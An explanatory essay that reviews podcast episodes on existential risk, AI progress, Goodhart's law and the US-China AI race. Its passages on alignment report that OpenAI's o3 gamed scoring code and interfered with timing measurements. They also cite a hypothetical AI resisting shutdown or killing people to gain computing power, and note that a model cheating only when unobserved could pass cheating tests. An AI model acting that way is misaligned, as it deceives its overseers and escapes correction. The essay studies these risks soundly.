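*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows why no solution feels comfortable. Trading a guaranteed benefit for a 99% chance of a vastly larger one seems worthwhile. But after 1,375 such trades, each lowering your chance by 1%, your chance of getting anything is about one in a million. You must either accept this, refuse at some point to give up even a little probability for any gain, however large, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Askell was right that the wager is hard to rebut, at least if a rebuttal must rest on a general rule with no unwelcome consequences.

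### Whether AI risk is a case of this kind

A listener's blog post, *Pascal's Wager* (2017), recalls a comment in the Askell episode about whether belief in climate change closely matches the wager. As in the wager, cutting emissions has a moderate cost whether or not the threat is real, and doing nothing could be disastrous if it is. But buying fire insurance fits that pattern too. Pascal's wager is suspicious because it would work just as well if the probability that God exists were a trillion times lower.

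Most people who worry about AI don't give such tiny probabilities. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Karnofsky, who had argued against far-fetched estimates, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years, and he made its risks a priority at Open Philanthropy. These numbers may be badly wrong, but that is a dispute about evidence, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them as tiny.

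One person's contribution may still be tiny. If the risk is 10% and a whole career reduces that risk by one part in 100,000, the career has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and its expected value is still 8,000 lives. Voting and getting vaccinated are similar in that each person's effect is small but the combined effect is large and visible.

Some arguments for working on existential risk resemble Pascal's mugging. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that the future could contain so many lives that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people. Anyone suspicious of Pascal's reasoning should be suspicious of this argument too. The case for working on AI risk doesn't need it if the risk is anywhere near 5%, so it matters a lot where such figures come from.

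### Toby Ord's odds

Ord published the best-known set of figures in *The Precipice* (2020). When he came on the show in December 2021, he discussed how to estimate such probabilities, what led him to take existential risk more seriously, and which risks he considers underrated or overrated.

He had come to the subject through his work on global poverty. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In the book, he explains that he was slow to turn to the future because present suffering felt so much more real. He came to believe that the dangers to humanity's future were just as urgent and even more neglected, and that future people were even less able to protect themselves than the poorest people today.

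These are some of his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
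| All causes, including others not listed | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and supervolcanoes are a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids, though asteroids get more attention. Climate change and nuclear war look overrated as direct causes of existential catastrophe, but Ord also thought they could make other catastrophes more likely. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) devotes part of the interview to such "risk factors".

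The estimates of natural risks have the firmest basis. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the odds of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. We have no such record for AI. Ord started from the common expert view that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. To reach his estimate of 1 in 10, he must have thought that such AI would have about a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe. The one-in-five figure is a judgment, and he warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

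The main criticism of the figures is that they rest on the judgment of one person, or at best a small group of like-minded people. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes a broader version of this criticism and was published the same month as the episode. Other forecasters have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped organize, people with excellent forecasting records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the one Ord estimated, but that probably explains only part of the difference from his figure. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and barely changed their estimates.

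The forecasters' record doesn't show who was right. They put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Two systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the better forecasters by more than the experts, but a group can misjudge how capable AI will become and still be right about how dangerous it is.

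The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If the risk stays at 1 in 6 every century, humanity will survive five more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add one more. High risk therefore makes reducing it less valuable in the long run, unless the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. Ord believes that it can, and calls that state "existential security". The long-term argument, including Wiblin's comparison with growth, depends on whether he is right, but the common-sense case does not because it counts only people alive today.

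Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), mostly describing which way each risk had moved. He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming to expect. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He saw both good and bad developments in pandemics and AI. The shift toward language models reassured him somewhat, because they learn from human writing and seemed less alien than the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote *The Precipice*. He was also somewhat reassured by governments' new interest in AI risk, but he worried that companies were now racing to build more powerful systems.

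## How fast AI is advancing, what could go wrong, and the race with China

Ord's estimate for AI combined a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive with a guess about how its arrival would go. Four interviews in 2018 and 2019 covered the evidence for such judgments. Two of the guests, Peter Eckersley and Helen Toner, were among the 26 people who wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile governments might exploit AI.

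### Measuring progress

Eckersley had been chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* (June 2017), Eckersley asked what the ratio of hype to real progress in AI was, because EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start treating as legal, political or safety problems.

Peter Eckersley and his colleague Yomna Nasser divided the field into problems such as game playing, reading comprehension, computer vision and getting neural networks to write programs. They collected published test results for each problem and plotted them by date, alongside a human score where one existed. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, they invited researchers to add new results and to look for problems that lacked a good test.

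Progress at the time was very uneven. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photo belongs to. The best entry was wrong 28% of the time in 2010 and about 2% in 2017, while a trained person who tried the task was wrong about 5% of the time. Programs that wrote other programs were far behind and could write only very short ones.

Even a score above the human level could overstate a system's ability. In October 2018, the month of Eckersley's interview, Google's BERT model beat the human score on a popular reading test. A year earlier, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown that older systems did well on that test by learning something narrower than reading. When they added one distracting sentence to each passage, the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%.

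In the second part of *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence* (2018), Eckersley and Galef debated whether recent progress in AI was cause for optimism. The test results gave good reason to expect more capable systems, but whether they are good news depends on who uses them and whether anyone can control them.

Eckersley's paper from that winter, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, was cautious on the second point. Philosophers have proved that no way of comparing possible populations satisfies a short list of principles that most people find obvious. Eckersley concluded that a powerful AI system shouldn't pursue one fixed objective, and that its designers should make it uncertain about what is right.

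EFF has since archived the notebook and warns that it is out of date. Any collection of separate tests ages quickly, because a test becomes useless for comparing models once they all get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by merging many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the method behind Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α:

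expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models take overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare even two models that never took the same test, and a hard new test can replace an old one that has become too easy.

On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Extending the trend in the best scores gives a simple forecast of future models' abilities. Epoch AI also estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold each year. It proposes watching the index for acceleration, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

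The index is much better than EFF's charts at showing how fast models are improving. But its points have no natural meaning, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130 in any useful sense. Eckersley and Nasser said they were ultimately interested in what their data implied about AI's effects, and a single number doesn't help much with that.

### Why people disagree about AI risk

Four months before her April 2019 interview, Kelsey Piper published *The Case for Taking AI Seriously as a Threat to Humanity* in Vox. In one of her scenarios, people ask an AI system to estimate a number with high confidence. The system has no hostility toward people, but it works out that it could be more confident if it had all the world's computers, and that killing everyone would give it free use of them.

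Someone might reject this story because they think advanced AI is a long way off, that its designers will easily avoid such mistakes, or that nothing we do now would help. Each objection requires different evidence, and someone can hold one without the others.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, raised the objection about timing in 2015 by comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers' forecasts at the time were inconsistent. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 352 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. But when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same question, they gave 2138. In the 2023 survey, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

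Since then, the debate has shifted to much shorter timelines. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. That range is wide for planning, but even 20 years is too soon for the comparison with Mars to hold.

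The dispute over whether alignment is hard has narrowed less. Piper described simulated creatures that researchers tried to teach to jump by rewarding them for how high their feet rose. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. An optimist could reply that programmers notice such bugs and fix them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun added that evolution gave people a drive to dominate, and that a machine could be intelligent without one. Stuart Russell has given the usual response, that even without such a drive, a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

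Later evidence supports both sides. Modern language models are very good at working out what people mean, and one asked to design a jumping animal would know that a pole was wrong. But a model can understand a request and still not act on it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluator METR described a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. The model instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with how its speed was measured. When METR asked whether this kind of cheating was what the user had intended, the model answered no ten times out of ten. After this, it is hard to argue that such failures occur only in toy simulations. It is still unclear whether developers can prevent them in much more capable systems.

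The skeptics' best argument against early safety research was that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing what it will look like. That research has had mixed results. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose the better of two short clips about 900 times. OpenAI later used this method to train ChatGPT, so research done partly for safety proved very useful, though it also helped make a commercial product. Work on more abstract questions has had much less influence on today's systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which specialized in that work, announced in 2024 that it was turning mainly to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

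Early work therefore seems to help most when it uses systems similar to the ones that eventually matter. The objection that it is too soon to start was reasonable in 2018, but it mostly no longer applies because researchers can now study the systems they are worried about.

### When a measure becomes a target

Piper's jumping creatures are an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim's episode covered the law's dynamics and some possible solutions, according to Rationally Speaking (2019). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, had separated four ways in which a measure can stop tracking the goal. They built on Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each with the example of a person who uses height to judge basketball ability:

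| Variant | What goes wrong | Basketball example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for error | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3" |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Changing one thing doesn't change the other | Someone takes up basketball to grow taller |
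| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Players lie about their height |

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an applicant's test score is true quality plus random noise, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

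When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an applicant who scores two units above average will on average be only one unit above average in quality. The employer should still hire the top scorer, but should expect that person to be a little worse than the score suggests.

The correction can change the decision when some tests are more reliable than others. If a second applicant scores 1.5 on a test with a third as much noise variance, the fraction is three quarters and the expected quality is about 1.1, so the second applicant is the better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

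How well that remedy works depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the law is weak when errors follow a bell curve but can be strong when huge errors are fairly common. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among them a higher score can go with lower quality.

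*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the problem on language models. One AI model served as the judge in place of humans, and a second learned to imitate its ratings. The researchers then optimized a language model to get high ratings from the imitator. The imitator's ratings kept rising, but the judge's rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one the imitator rated highest, the judge's rating closely followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the optimization had moved the answers from the starting model's. The judge's rating peaks when d reaches α/2β, and further optimization lowers it.

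The causal variant could contribute to this. If informative answers tend to be long, an imitator may learn to reward length, and the language model will pad its answers without making them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a company that picks a windy site and builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

The classic example of the adversarial variant is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Training an AI system with rewards creates a similar incentive. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out this variant because models of the time were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately. It warned that its formulas might fail once models could do so.

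METR measured how often o3 took advantage of this incentive. The model gamed the scoring in 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the difference arose because the model could see all of the scoring code in the research tasks. Hiding that code therefore seems to help, though these 2025 figures are a poor guide to newer models. Tests for cheating can be gamed too, because a model that cheated only when nobody could catch it would score well.

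*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes two of the four categories, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind isn't what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair. Goodhart was describing patterns that collapse when someone tries to use them for control, whereas an employer who hires someone for a lucky test score will be disappointed even if no applicant ever reacts to the test. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing a high but not extreme score for the extremal kind, and checking that the measure really causes the goal for the causal kind. For the adversarial kind, it suggests little beyond keeping the measure secret, which probably wouldn't work against a system smarter than its designers.

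### China's capabilities

Helen Toner's episode, five months before Manheim's, included a good example of a measure that people trusted too much. Galef brought up the often-cited fact that China published more deep learning papers than the United States. Toner replied that the count was somewhat informative, but she was frustrated by how central it had become.

Chinese universities had been paying researchers to publish, and the average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000 in 2016. Such payments make paper counts a worse measure of research quality. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop offering them.

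According to Rationally Speaking, Toner explained why measures of China's AI capabilities were overstated. She was still making this case four years later, when she, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese language models were two to three years behind the best American ones.

The gap is now far smaller. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. This comparison may understate the American lead somewhat, because American companies often finish models well before they release them. Toner's warning about crude measures still holds, but her conclusion about Chinese models is out of date. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with President Trump's claim that the United States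 is leading "by a lot", which also fits poorly with a lead of months.

### Whether it is a race

Toner and Galef also discussed how Chinese and American AI scientists' views differ. The best figures from the period are on timing and come from Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave a median estimate of 28 years until machines could outperform people at every task, while those who had been undergraduates in the United States gave 76 years. At least some leading scientists agree about the dangers. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which called for much stronger government oversight.

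The episode's description calls the idea of an "AI arms race" flawed. One reason to think so is that AI has so many uses. Toner's interview with 80,000 Hours three months later compared machine learning to electricity, which changed warfare but mattered far more for everything else. Unlike building more missiles, which makes a rival country less safe, using AI to find a new drug may well help the rival's patients.

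Talk of a race can also increase the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that could get ahead by skimping on safety. Disaster became more likely when the teams were more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they knew more about one another's progress, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. If the model is right, a gap of a few months between teams is more dangerous than a gap of a few years.

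Toner's objection still applies to most uses of AI, but it fits the competition to build the most capable models less well than it did in 2019. Both governments now treat that competition as a matter of national security. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin still rejects the idea of a race, and in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* he dismisses the belief that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. The decision whether to slow down probably depends most on whether he is right about that, which neither country has tested.

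The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Toner told Wiblin in a later interview that there was very little agreement on what the controls were for. She said politicians could support almost anything that would hurt China without saying how they would know whether it had worked.

The controls clearly haven't kept Chinese companies years behind, although the gap might be smaller without them. Chinese companies could also get around them by using American chips in data centers abroad. Even so, the controls have hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American policy has also wavered, as one would expect if nobody agreed on its purpose. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August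 it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

Toner and Galef discussed reasons for both optimism and pessimism about cooperation between the United States and China, and later events offer some support for both. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which recognized that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but issued no joint statement.

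That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the commitment in writing. The promise was narrow and included no way to check that either side kept it.
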